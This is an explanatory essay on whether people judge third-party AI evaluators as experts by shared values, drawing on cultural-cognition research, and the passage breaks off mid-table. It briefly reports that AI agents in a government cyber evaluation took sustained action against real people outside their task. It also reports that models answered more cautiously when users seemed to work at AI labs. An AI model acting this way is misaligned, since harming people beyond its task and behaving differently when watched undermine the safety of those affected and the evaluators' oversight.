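# Whether people accept AI auditors as experts only when they share their values

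## Who evaluates frontier models, and what it means to be seen as an expert

Third-party evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Much of their effort goes into testing for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Few people can repeat the tests, so an evaluator's work is useful only if others believe it. Research on other risks suggests that values affect this belief. In 2011, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman found that Americans with different values disagreed about which well-credentialed scientists were experts. People may disagree about AI auditors in the same way. A stronger claim is that people accept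 an auditor as an expert only when the auditor shares their values.

### One finding, two readers

On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that, unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

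AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what members of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

A union organiser and a small business owner, neither of whom has ever attacked a network, might read about this and react differently. The organiser thinks large companies do harm when unrestrained and that government should restrain them, and so is inclined to believe the institute. The business owner is tired of inspectors and thinks officials exaggerate dangers to widen their own powers. She notices the disabled safeguards and the setup error, and wonders whether there are other problems she can't see. Her doubts are reasonable, since a specialist would weigh the same caveats. But if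 AISI had reported that the models were harmless, she might have seen no reason to doubt competent engineers, and the organiser might have looked for caveats instead.

### The kinds of evaluator

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its most relevant work here is measuring what a model managed to do, how often, and under what conditions. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two bodies sometimes work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Among other things, the assessment measures how often the model could turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack.

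METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), has generous support from donors. It runs tests and also makes judgments about risk, which draw on more than test scores. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

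Commercial assurance firms such as Schellman come from a different tradition, accounting and security assessment. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), describes the work in *Schellman CEO* as assessing a company's safeguards against defined criteria and issuing an opinion that customers, boards and regulators can use. A buyer may learn a good deal from such an opinion about how a developer manages risk, but little about whether the model can break into a network.

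Academics also do this work, usually on a smaller scale. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk and says he has audited about 30 AI companies. University researchers also publish test methods and critiques of others' tests.

Standards bodies write the criteria that auditors apply. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, created SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC, an AI insurance company, now jointly offer a service that combines SOC 2 with technical tests of AI agents and repeats those tests every quarter. A standards body could also test models itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI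 were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

People call much of this "auditing", but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets the relevant standards. By these definitions, AISI's Zero Energy report is an evaluation, and Schellman sells audits. The definition of an audit leaves open who judges whether the auditor is qualified.

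### Why most readers cannot check

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information would not by itself let outsiders judge a frontier model, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that the model found in widely used software and mobile devices, but only in general terms, because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use. Publishing the proof that a sceptical reader might ask for would mean publishing something close to a set of instructions for an attack.

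Contracts and company secrets also limit what evaluators can report. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual agreements, which give developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR had a version of this problem with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

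Specialists with good access also have trouble evaluating models. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the task the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The person running a test can therefore get misleading results. Chiodo complains that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

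When the organiser and the business owner decide whether to trust an evaluator, they are judging someone who also has to trust the developer about some things. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer, and that level is not yet feasible.

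### Competence, independence, values and authority

The question "Do you trust this evaluator?" combines at least four others. Does the evaluator have the knowledge and skill to get the answer right? Is it free of ties that could bias its judgment? Does it share your values? Should its answer determine what happens next?

The literature on auditing already distinguishes competence from independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, lists added independence and added expertise as separate benefits of third-party assessment. The two often conflict. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The people who know a model best therefore mostly work for its developer.

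Authority is a separate matter. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at who does the auditing in nine high-risk regimes and splits the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. In frontier AI, the evaluator often has no say over the outcome. In Desai's example, an assessor finds a serious vulnerability, and the developer decides whether to run more tests, fix the problem or restrict the release.

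The two readers show that a person can trust an evaluator in some respects and not in others. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most evaluation work. The organiser could read this and still believe that AISI is independent of OpenAI and shares his values, while doubting that it is competent to run such tests safely. The business owner could decide that the engineers are first-rate and independent of any company, but that AISI doesn't share her values and that no government body should have a say in what OpenAI may sell.

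The claim is that a lack of shared values lowers perceived expertise. Her objection would not support this, because she has accepted AISI as an expert. To fit the claim, she would have to think the engineers do not know what they are doing because she does not share their values. A survey that measures only "trust" cannot distinguish these cases.

Independence and values are harder to keep separate than the other pairs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with desks alongside the staff. In Krywko's article the law professor Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects that auditors who go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Even if no money changes hands, the auditors may come to see things as the company does, which would make a loss of independence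 look a lot like a change of values.

### Worldviews, and two kinds of match

Researchers who study how values shape beliefs about risk often describe those values as cultural worldviews, meaning a person's position on two scales. The scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism covers whether established roles and authority should decide who gets what and who gives orders, or whether society should level such differences. The scale from individualism to communitarianism covers whether people should look after themselves without interference, or whether the community owes its members security and may limit their choices to provide it. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Surveys place people on the scales by asking how far they agree with statements on topics such as government and equality.

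The organiser is probably an egalitarian and a communitarian. The business owner is an individualist, but her view of hierarchy is not yet clear. Worldviews overlap with party politics but are not the same. A conservative who wants a strong state to keep order and a libertarian who wants a small one may vote the same way but could react differently to news that an AI model can break into company networks.

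Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risks and facts that fit the values of one's group. With an evaluator, it could work in two ways. In a value match, the audience sees the source as holding the same values as itself. In a position match, the source's conclusion is the one the audience was already disposed to believe. Suppose the business owner starts out thinking that talk of dangerous AI is overblown:

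| | Reports a dangerous capability | Finds no dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator with free-market views** | Value match only | Value match and position match |
| **Evaluator who favours regulation** | Neither | Position match only |

Outside an experiment, evaluators probably tend to match a person on both values and position or on neither, and these cases cannot show which match affects how expert they seem. Mixed cases can, such as a free-market evaluator who reports that the model is dangerous. If the business owner rates this evaluator as more expert than a pro-regulation one with the same credentials and finding, value match matters. If she lowers her rating of both once they report danger, position match matters.

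Audiences also guess evaluators' values from their conclusions. Most people know nothing about the politics of AISI's staff, but an evaluator who announces that a model can hack a company may sound like they want new rules. A position mismatch can therefore look like a value mismatch, even if the evaluator has no view on regulation.

### Three audiences, and the word "only"

The claim needs to be tested separately on three audiences, since it could be true of one and false of another. Members of the public mostly learn about evaluations from headlines and have little idea who ran them. Political and professional elites, such as legislators, officials, journalists and AI researchers, are more likely to know the evaluators by name, and some have worked with them. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability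 demands a response* (2026), so at least one expert body took the finding seriously. However, the Centre was hardly a detached audience, since it had reviewed the test's design.

The remaining audience consists of institutions that formally accept or reject auditors, such as regulators, accreditation bodies and large customers that demand an audit before they buy. These institutions can accept an auditor whom much of the public distrusts, provided the auditor meets their written requirements, but often those requirements do not exist yet. Desai, whose firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules, points out that the White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which AI companies committed to outside assessment, does not define who qualifies to do it or what independence requires. Without such definitions, officials have to use their own judgment, which their worldviews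 may influence.

The word "only" makes the claim much stronger than the usual finding in this kind of research, which is that values make a difference. If, hypothetically, 80% of people who share an evaluator's values accept it as expert and 55% of people who don't share them also do, values have a large effect, but the claim is still false. For "only" to hold, almost nobody with different values could accept the evaluator, even if it had strong credentials and no financial ties to the developer.

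## The 2011 study of values and perceived scientific expertise

The best-known evidence that values affect who counts as an expert comes from *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). In it, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman examined why Americans kept disagreeing about facts on which expert scientists largely agreed. They suspected that nearly everyone wants to side with scientists, but that people with different values have different impressions of who the experts are and what most of them think. A popular competing explanation was that some people don't respect science.

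In July 2009, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American adults about climate change, the burial of nuclear waste, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Americans with different worldviews were already arguing about all three. The study combined an ordinary survey of what participants thought most scientists believed with an experiment on whom they would accept as an expert.

### How the study measured worldviews

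Participants responded to six agree-or-disagree statements on each of the two worldview scales. Kahan gives the wording in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. The hierarchy scale includes "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and the individualism scale includes "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Three statements on each scale lean one way and three lean the other, so someone who agrees with everything scores near the middle.

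Cronbach's alpha, a common check on a scale like this, measures how consistently people respond to the different items. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.7 as good enough. The two scales had alphas of 0.87 and 0.81, so the items on each seem to measure something in common.

A person's two scores place them in one of four groups, and the study mainly compares two of them. Egalitarian communitarians, such as the union organiser, tend to see industry as a source of unfairness and are more willing to believe it is dangerous. Hierarchical individualists dislike restrictions on commerce and tend to take claims of danger as an attack on the competence of the people in charge. The small business owner, an individualist, would belong to this group if she also scored as hierarchical.

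### What people thought most scientists believed

The survey asked participants whether most expert scientists agree with each of four statements, most disagree, or expert scientists are divided. The statements were that global temperatures are increasing, that human activity is causing global warming, that nuclear waste can be stored safely deep underground, and that letting law-abiding adults carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime.

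About four in five egalitarian communitarians thought that most experts agree temperatures are rising, compared with about one in five hierarchical individualists. The gap was about as large on whether most experts agree that humans are causing the warming. Hierarchical individualists most often answered that scientists were divided, and few thought scientists had rejected the idea of climate change.

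The gap on nuclear waste was smaller and in the opposite direction, with hierarchical individualists more likely to think that experts consider burial safe. They were also more likely to think that experts believe concealed handguns reduce crime. The paper's text gives the gun result backwards, but its chart shows the direction given here, which also fits the study's other results.

Kahan and colleagues then compared these perceptions with reports by the US National Academy of Sciences. Egalitarian communitarians mostly agreed with the Academy on climate change, but not on nuclear waste, where the Academy's reports supported deep burial. On guns, the Academy had found the evidence too weak to support either side, so anyone who saw a consensus was wrong. In a later commentary, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, wrote that all the groups were as likely to be mistaken as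 correct across the issues, and that no group saw its own prevailing view as contrary to the scientific consensus.

This is some evidence against the idea that one side simply rejects expertise. If the same holds for AI, people who dismiss an evaluator's warning will often believe that most real experts agree with them. But a survey of this kind can't show what causes that belief. People might form their impression of the experts from their values, or they might have read different newspapers.

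### Which authors people accepted as experts

In the experiment, people with different values judged the same authors. Participants imagined that a friend was undecided about one of three issues and planned to read a book on it. They saw a short description of the book's fictional author and an excerpt from the book. The authors had elite credentials, including posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences.

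Every participant saw the same credentials, but the excerpt varied at random. In the "high risk" version of the climate book, the author wrote that humans were clearly causing dangerous warming. In the "low risk" version, the same author wrote that it was too early to draw that conclusion. Depending on the version, the nuclear author said that burying waste was dangerous or safe, and the gun author said that concealed-carry laws increased or reduced violent crime. Participants then said how strongly they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert on the subject.

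The results on climate change were the most striking:

| Share who called the climate author an expert | High-risk author | Low-risk author |
|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian communitarians** | 88% | 47% |
| **Hierarchical individualists** | 23% | 86% |

Both groups saw a professor as less of an expert when the professor disagreed with them. Changing the excerpt lowered the professor's perceived expertise by 41 points among egalitarian communitarians and 63 points among hierarchical individualists.

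The pattern was the same on the other two issues. Hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept the author as an expert if he thought concealed handguns or buried nuclear waste safe, and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to do so if he thought them dangerous. The study's statistical model, which compares people who lean clearly towards one group or the other on both scales, put the two groups roughly 60 points apart on guns but only 20 to 30 points apart on nuclear waste. Some percentages differ by a few points between the paper's text and its charts, but not enough to change the pattern.

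The experiment is strong evidence that people judge a well-credentialed author partly by the author's conclusion. It is weaker evidence about AI auditors, partly because the survey item combined "trustworthy" with "knowledgeable". Someone who thought the author knowledgeable but biased would have to disagree with the item, so the study doesn't show that a mismatch in values lowers perceived competence specifically.

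The experiment also varied the author's position, not the author's values, so it measured the effect of a match in position. Some participants probably guessed the author's politics, since an American who warned about climate change in 2009 was likely to be on the left, but measuring the effect of a match in values requires experiments that vary the author's values. A participant with good reasons for an existing belief might also reasonably doubt an author who contradicts it.

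The results don't support the claim that people accept experts *only* when they agree with them. Nearly half of egalitarian communitarians accepted the expertise of a climate author whose conclusion they mostly disagreed with, and acceptance of about half was common when the author and the group were mismatched. Even the lowest acceptance rate was 23%, though that is low enough to worry an evaluator who has bad news to report.

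### From recognised experts to a perceived consensus

Kahan and colleagues thought the experiment helped explain the survey. People form an impression of what most experts think by remembering the experts they have come across. If they don't count some of those people as experts, their impression will be skewed, even if they have seen the same reports as everyone else.

Suppose ten evaluators test an AI model. Seven report that it is dangerous and three report that it is not. Two groups of readers see all ten reports. The first group recognises evaluators as experts at the same rates as the egalitarian communitarians in the 2011 study recognised the climate authors, and the second group does so at the same rates as the hierarchical individualists.

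On average, the first group recognises as experts 6.16 of the seven evaluators who say "dangerous" (88%) and 1.41 of the three who say "not dangerous" (47%), so 81% of its experts (6.16 of 7.57) say "dangerous". The second group recognises 1.61 of the seven and 2.58 of the three, so most of its experts say "not dangerous" and only 38% say "dangerous".

More generally, if a share *p* of evaluators say "dangerous", and a group recognises a share *a* of those evaluators and a share *b* of the others, the share of its recognised experts who say "dangerous" is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The same recognition rates give quite different results as the evaluators' real agreement changes:

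| Evaluators who say "dangerous" | As the first group sees it | As the second group sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 56% | 15% |
| 7 of 10 | 81% | 38% |
| 9 of 10 | 94% | 71% |

The first group can also misjudge the majority, seeing most evaluators say "dangerous" when only four of the ten do. When nine of the ten do, both groups can identify the majority view. If 97 out of 100 did, the second group would see about 90% agreement. Selective recognition therefore matters most when experts are moderately divided, because people still mostly recognize near-unanimous agreement.

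This example is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the climate rates apply to AI evaluators, and few readers will see ten reports on one model. The example also assumes that people ignore everyone they don't recognise as an expert. The 2011 study measured recognition in one part and perceived consensus in the other, but it did not observe anyone judging a series of authors and then estimating what most experts think.

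### Whether announcing a consensus divides people

If people filter experts in this way, they might also filter announcements that experts agree. Critics of the 2011 paper interpreted it as predicting that such announcements would polarise people further, and tested this mostly on climate change.

The Cultural Cognition Project commentary describes an early test in the centre of Perth, Australia. Stephan Lewandowsky, Gilles Gignac and Samuel Vaughan first asked 200 people about climate change, the link between HIV and AIDS, and the link between smoking and lung cancer. People's beliefs about these depended on what they thought scientists believed. In an experiment with another 100 people, the researchers told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing warming. Those people became more likely to believe it themselves, and the effect was larger among people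 who strongly favoured free markets.

Kahan's group liked the first finding, which supported its view that the public disagrees about what science says, not about whether to respect it. The group wrote that the second finding "should definitely raise informed eyebrows". If hearing about the consensus would convince free-market individualists that humans cause warming, it was unclear why they weren't already convinced. They might have been getting information that differed from everyone else's, or they might have seen similar information and credited it selectively. The 2011 experiment supports the second explanation, because the two groups judged the same authors, but it doesn't rule out the first.

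The argument became sharper over the "gateway belief model", in which learning that scientists agree changes what people believe about climate change and how much they worry, and those changes then increase support for action. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported support for the model in 2015 from an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Two years later, Kahan reanalysed their data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*. He agreed that people who saw a message putting scientific agreement at 97% raised their estimate of that agreement, by about 13 points compared with a control group that had read unrelated news. Nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97%, so some may have been repeating it.

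The message changed other opinions much less. On a scale of 0 to 100, it raised belief that climate change was happening by about 2.5 points more than the control stories did, and support for action by about 2 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The effects on worry and on belief in human causes were significant but also very small. Kahan argued that the original statistical model had obscured this. The model tested the message's effect only on perceived consensus, and the remaining links in the chain were correlations across all participants, including those who had never seen the message.

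van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replied that a message can work through intermediate beliefs even when its overall effect is too small to detect. They also pointed out that the control group had only 115 people, against 989 who saw a message, which made small effects hard to find. They had since repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans split evenly between the two conditions. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points among those who saw the message and 0.6 points among those who didn't. Belief that humans were causing warming rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.07 in the control group. *The Gateway Belief Model* presents this replication as the first large-scale confirmation of the theory.

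Kahan had already objected that a huge sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. He has a point about policy support, but the replication makes it hard to say that the message changes only the estimate of agreement. The two sides disagree more about whether such small effects matter than about their size.

Most of the evidence goes against the prediction about polarisation that van der Linden and colleagues attribute to Kahan. Even in Kahan's reanalysis, the message raised Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats', although the small control group makes the exact difference unreliable. One experiment by John Cook and Lewandowsky found that the message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views, but van der Linden and colleagues note that a larger American study by the same researchers and Ullrich Ecker did not reproduce this.

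Another worry was that conservatives would resent being told what to think. Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz (2019), in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance*, found no sign of this among Republicans, conservatives or people already dismissive of climate change. People who questioned climate change were more likely to call the consensus message manipulative, but seeing the message did not make them more likely to do so.

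Most of this research was American. The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Its 10,527 participants saw a 97% message, an updated message adding that 88% of the experts surveyed called climate change a crisis, or a control message. The 97% message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in human causes by 0.10 and worry by 0.05, but had no clear effect on support for public action. The updated message was no more effective than the 97% message.

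People on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, but they also started with lower estimates and had further to move, so this is not clear evidence against cultural cognition. When a left-leaning person and a right-leaning person started with the same estimate, the left-leaning person was likely to move more. Values may therefore have reduced the corrections without reversing them. The samples came from social media, and 68% of the participants had a university degree. Participants' average estimate of scientific agreement was already 85%, so the study provides little evidence about people who strongly believe that scientists are split.

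Researchers have started testing consensus messages outside the laboratory and on other subjects. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) used short doorstep conversations with 158 Americans, a more realistic setting but a small sample. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI. Both experiments concerned beneficial uses, though, and people could respond differently to an announcement that evaluators agree a model is dangerous.

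None of these experiments repeats the 2011 test of who counts as an expert. In that test, people judged one author at a time, whereas a consensus message gives them the share of scientists who agree. Someone might doubt the expertise of most individual scientists who warn about the climate and still accept a figure of 97%. So the messaging results and the 2011 result can both be right, and van der Linden and colleagues themselves call the choice between the two theories a false dilemma.

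For AI evaluators, a joint statement might therefore correct people's impressions of what evaluators think, even among people who distrust some of them individually. It would probably do less to change how dangerous people think the model is, and less still to change what they want the government to do. It would also require real agreement among the evaluators. The 27-country study raises the possibility that even 88% agreement was too low to persuade people, and agreement among seven out of ten evaluators would be lower than that.

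Researchers also disagree about whether the two political sides behave alike. The 2011 study suggests that they roughly do, since both groups gave lower ratings to authors who disagreed with them. But *Worldview-motivated rejection of science and the norms of science* reports that American surveys have repeatedly linked the rejection of scientific evidence to right-wing or libertarian worldviews, with little evidence of rejection on the left. These findings are partly compatible, because doubting one professor differs from rejecting a settled body of evidence. The choice of topics also matters, since in the 2011 study egalitarian communitarians were the group further from the National Academy's position on nuclear waste.

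### Objections to the worldview scales

All the results by group in the 2011 study depend on the two scales, which have critics. Some of these critics accept Douglas and Wildavsky's theory but think Kahan measures its concepts badly.

The scales were meant to fix problems with earlier ones. In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Other researchers often found that the items within each scale correlated only weakly with each other. A person could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, which are supposed to be opposites. The theory makes no clear prediction about what such a person will fear. Kahan solved this by making hierarchy and egalitarianism opposite ends of one scale, and individualism and communitarianism opposite ends of another.

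This left no place for fatalists, who think they have little control over their lives and that trying to reduce risks is futile. Many cultural theorists put them where hierarchy and individualism meet. Kahan instead puts the "Marlboro Man" there, a rancher who resents outside interference but expects everyone on the ranch to know their place. He says he never understood why those values would make anyone a fatalist, and that his research has confirmed his version's predictions. That is a fair defence of the scales for climate change or guns, but the missing group may matter more with AI. Someone who believes nobody can control the technology might ignore every evaluator, whatever the evaluator's values, and the two scales do not directly identify such people.

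Another objection, from the anthropologist Steve Rayner, is that worldviews come from institutions and don't belong to individuals. He argued that people "flit like butterflies from context to context", taking on the outlook of wherever they are. Kahan replied that researchers could test this by moving people at random between places such as universities and trading floors and seeing whether their views of risk changed. He doubted that their views would change, but knew of nobody who had run the test. If Rayner is even partly right, a survey of officials at home might be a poor guide to how they treat an evaluator at work.

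Mary Douglas herself complained that the scales had an "American feel". Several of the hierarchy items are about race, sex roles and welfare, and Kahan suspected that just translating them would not work well elsewhere. He answered that the underlying values might exist in many countries even if the questions that reveal them differ. That seems reasonable, but a British study of attitudes to the AI Security Institute would then have to develop and check its own questions.

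International evidence also suggests that the American results may not generalize to other countries. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* describes a 26-country study in which people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did. The gap was especially large in wealthier democracies and English-speaking countries. The study used political ideology instead of Kahan's scales, so it doesn't test them directly, but it suggests that a link between values and trust in scientists is unusually easy to find in the United States.

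Another difficulty is specific to evaluators whose findings could lead to regulation. The individualism scale asks people directly whether government interferes too much. If people who say yes also distrust a government AI institute, the study may be measuring nearly the same attitude twice. The 2011 experiment largely avoided this problem because the experts it presented were professors, and only their conclusions changed. A study of AI evaluators could reduce the problem by including a university team or a private firm alongside the government institute.

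## How an expert's own values affect credibility

In their 2011 experiment, Kahan and colleagues varied only the expert's conclusion, so participants had to guess his values. The values of an AI auditor with a reputation are easier to infer, because people may already know who funds it, what its leaders have campaigned for, or which government set it up before they hear its findings. The closest evidence for this situation comes from studies in which people learn something about the source's values as well as its conclusion.

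### Salient value similarity

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed a theory of why people trust the institutions that manage risks. Most people can't tell whether a nuclear operator or a pesticide regulator is doing a good job, so they make an easier judgment about whether the people in charge seem to want the same things they do. The theory is called "salient value similarity" because only the values that matter in the situation count. For example, a passenger can disagree with a pilot about taxes without trusting the pilot any less, since both want to land safely.

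Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested the theory by surveying students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values produce social trust, a willingness to rely on those responsible for managing a technology. This trust makes the technology's benefits seem larger and its risks smaller. The model fitted the students' answers very well.

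Researchers in this tradition usually ask people how far an institution shares their goals, opinions and ways of thinking, and don't check what the institution really values. Relying on perceived similarity makes cause and effect hard to separate. A student who likes nuclear power might trust the people who run it for that reason, and then assume that they share her values. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that most studies of trust and risk are surveys that reveal little about causes, and calls for more experiments.

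The same difficulty affects *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), which applied the theory to artificial agents. The researchers gave some agents the values that a participant had ranked highest and gave others values from further down the list. Agents that participants rated as more similar to themselves also scored higher on trust, but participants supplied both ratings.

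The theory needs two adjustments to fit an AI auditor. First, it was developed for institutions that control a technology, where people who trust the institution feel safer about the technology. An auditor only reports on the technology, so people who trust an auditor that finds a dangerous capability should see the model as more dangerous. Second, later versions of the theory separate trust in a source's motives, which depends on similar values, from trust in its competence, which depends on its record. If so, people would not see an auditor as less expert because it doesn't share their values.

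### The HPV vaccine experiment

Kahan, Braman and colleagues varied an expert's values directly in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010). HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and in 2007 Americans were arguing about whether to make vaccination compulsory for schoolgirls. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to see the most risk in the vaccine, because compulsory vaccination might seem to condone teenage sex and take a decision away from families. They expected egalitarian communitarians to see the least. This reverses the usual pattern, in which hierarchical individualists play risks down.

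The researchers first had to create experts with recognisable values. They showed people photographs of men and asked them to guess how each man would respond to the statements on the worldview scales. In later rounds, they added lists of invented book titles and asked new people to guess. They ended up with four fictional advocates, one for each combination of the two scales. The hierarchical individualist's books included *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian's included *People Before Profit!* All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison.

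The main experiment had 1,538 American adults. One group of 254 gave their views on the vaccine without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read an argument for compulsory vaccination and one against it, from two unnamed policy experts. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments, each presented with an advocate's photograph, his book list and a note that he taught at a major university. Each of the four advocates could argue either side against any of the others, which gave 12 combinations, and the researchers assigned these at random.

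The researchers treated scores on the two worldview scales as coordinates. If a participant scores *H* on hierarchy and *I* on individualism, and people see an advocate as scoring *H*ₐ and *I*ₐ, the distance between them is √((*H* − *H*ₐ)² + (*I* − *I*ₐ)²). Subtracting the participant's distance to the vaccine's opponent from their distance to its supporter gives how much closer they are to the opponent. Each additional unit of closeness to the opponent raised perceived risk by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for the participant's own worldview.

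The table gives the estimated scores for a typical member of each group. Higher scores mean that people saw more risk relative to benefit.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No arguments** | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| **Arguments from unnamed experts** | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| **Expected pairing** | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| **Mixed pairing** | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
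| **Reversed pairing** | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

In the expected pairing, the advocate most like the participants made the argument they were inclined to accept, and the advocate least like them made the opposing argument. In the reversed pairing, the advocates swapped arguments, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. In the mixed pairing, the two advocates were equally close to the participants or equally distant from them.

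People therefore responded to the advocate's values separately from his conclusion. Compared with the mixed pairing, the reversed pairing removed about two-thirds of the gap between the groups. Hierarchical individualists still saw slightly more risk, even when an advocate with values like theirs said the vaccine was good and one with very different values said it was harmful.

Real pairings would usually have weaker effects, because the expected and reversed rows are the model's estimates for the closest and most distant advocates possible. The researchers ran the groups without named advocates in April and the groups with them in August, so comparisons between these two sets are less reliable than comparisons among the three pairings.

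The experiment measured persuasion, but participants didn't rate the advocates' knowledge or honesty. Kahan and colleagues say their results don't show how or why shared values made an advocate more credible. Participants might have thought the advocate who shared their values knew more about vaccines, or that he was equally knowledgeable but more honest.

An episode from the same dispute suggests that shared values can't make up for a financial tie. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered compulsory HPV vaccination, which some people took as a sign that conservative opposition was weakening. Then news emerged that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the state legislature overturned the order. This is only one case, and legislators may have had other reasons, but an auditor paid by the developer could face the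 same suspicion, even among people who like its politics.

### Advice about shapes from political allies

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked people directly about competence on a task unrelated to politics. American participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", supposedly learning from feedback what made a shape a blap, though there was no rule to learn. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics.

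After each answer, participants saw the answer of one of four advisers. They believed the advisers were earlier participants, but they were computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, no better than chance. Participants then rated each adviser's competence at the shape task from 0 to 100. Next, they sorted 120 more shapes, choosing each time which of two advisers to consult. They expected a bonus for doing well, which gave them a reason to choose the most accurate adviser.

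The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people completing both stages:

| Adviser | Rated competence (first, second experiment) | Share of choices (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar politics, 80% accurate** | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
| **Similar politics, 50% accurate** | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
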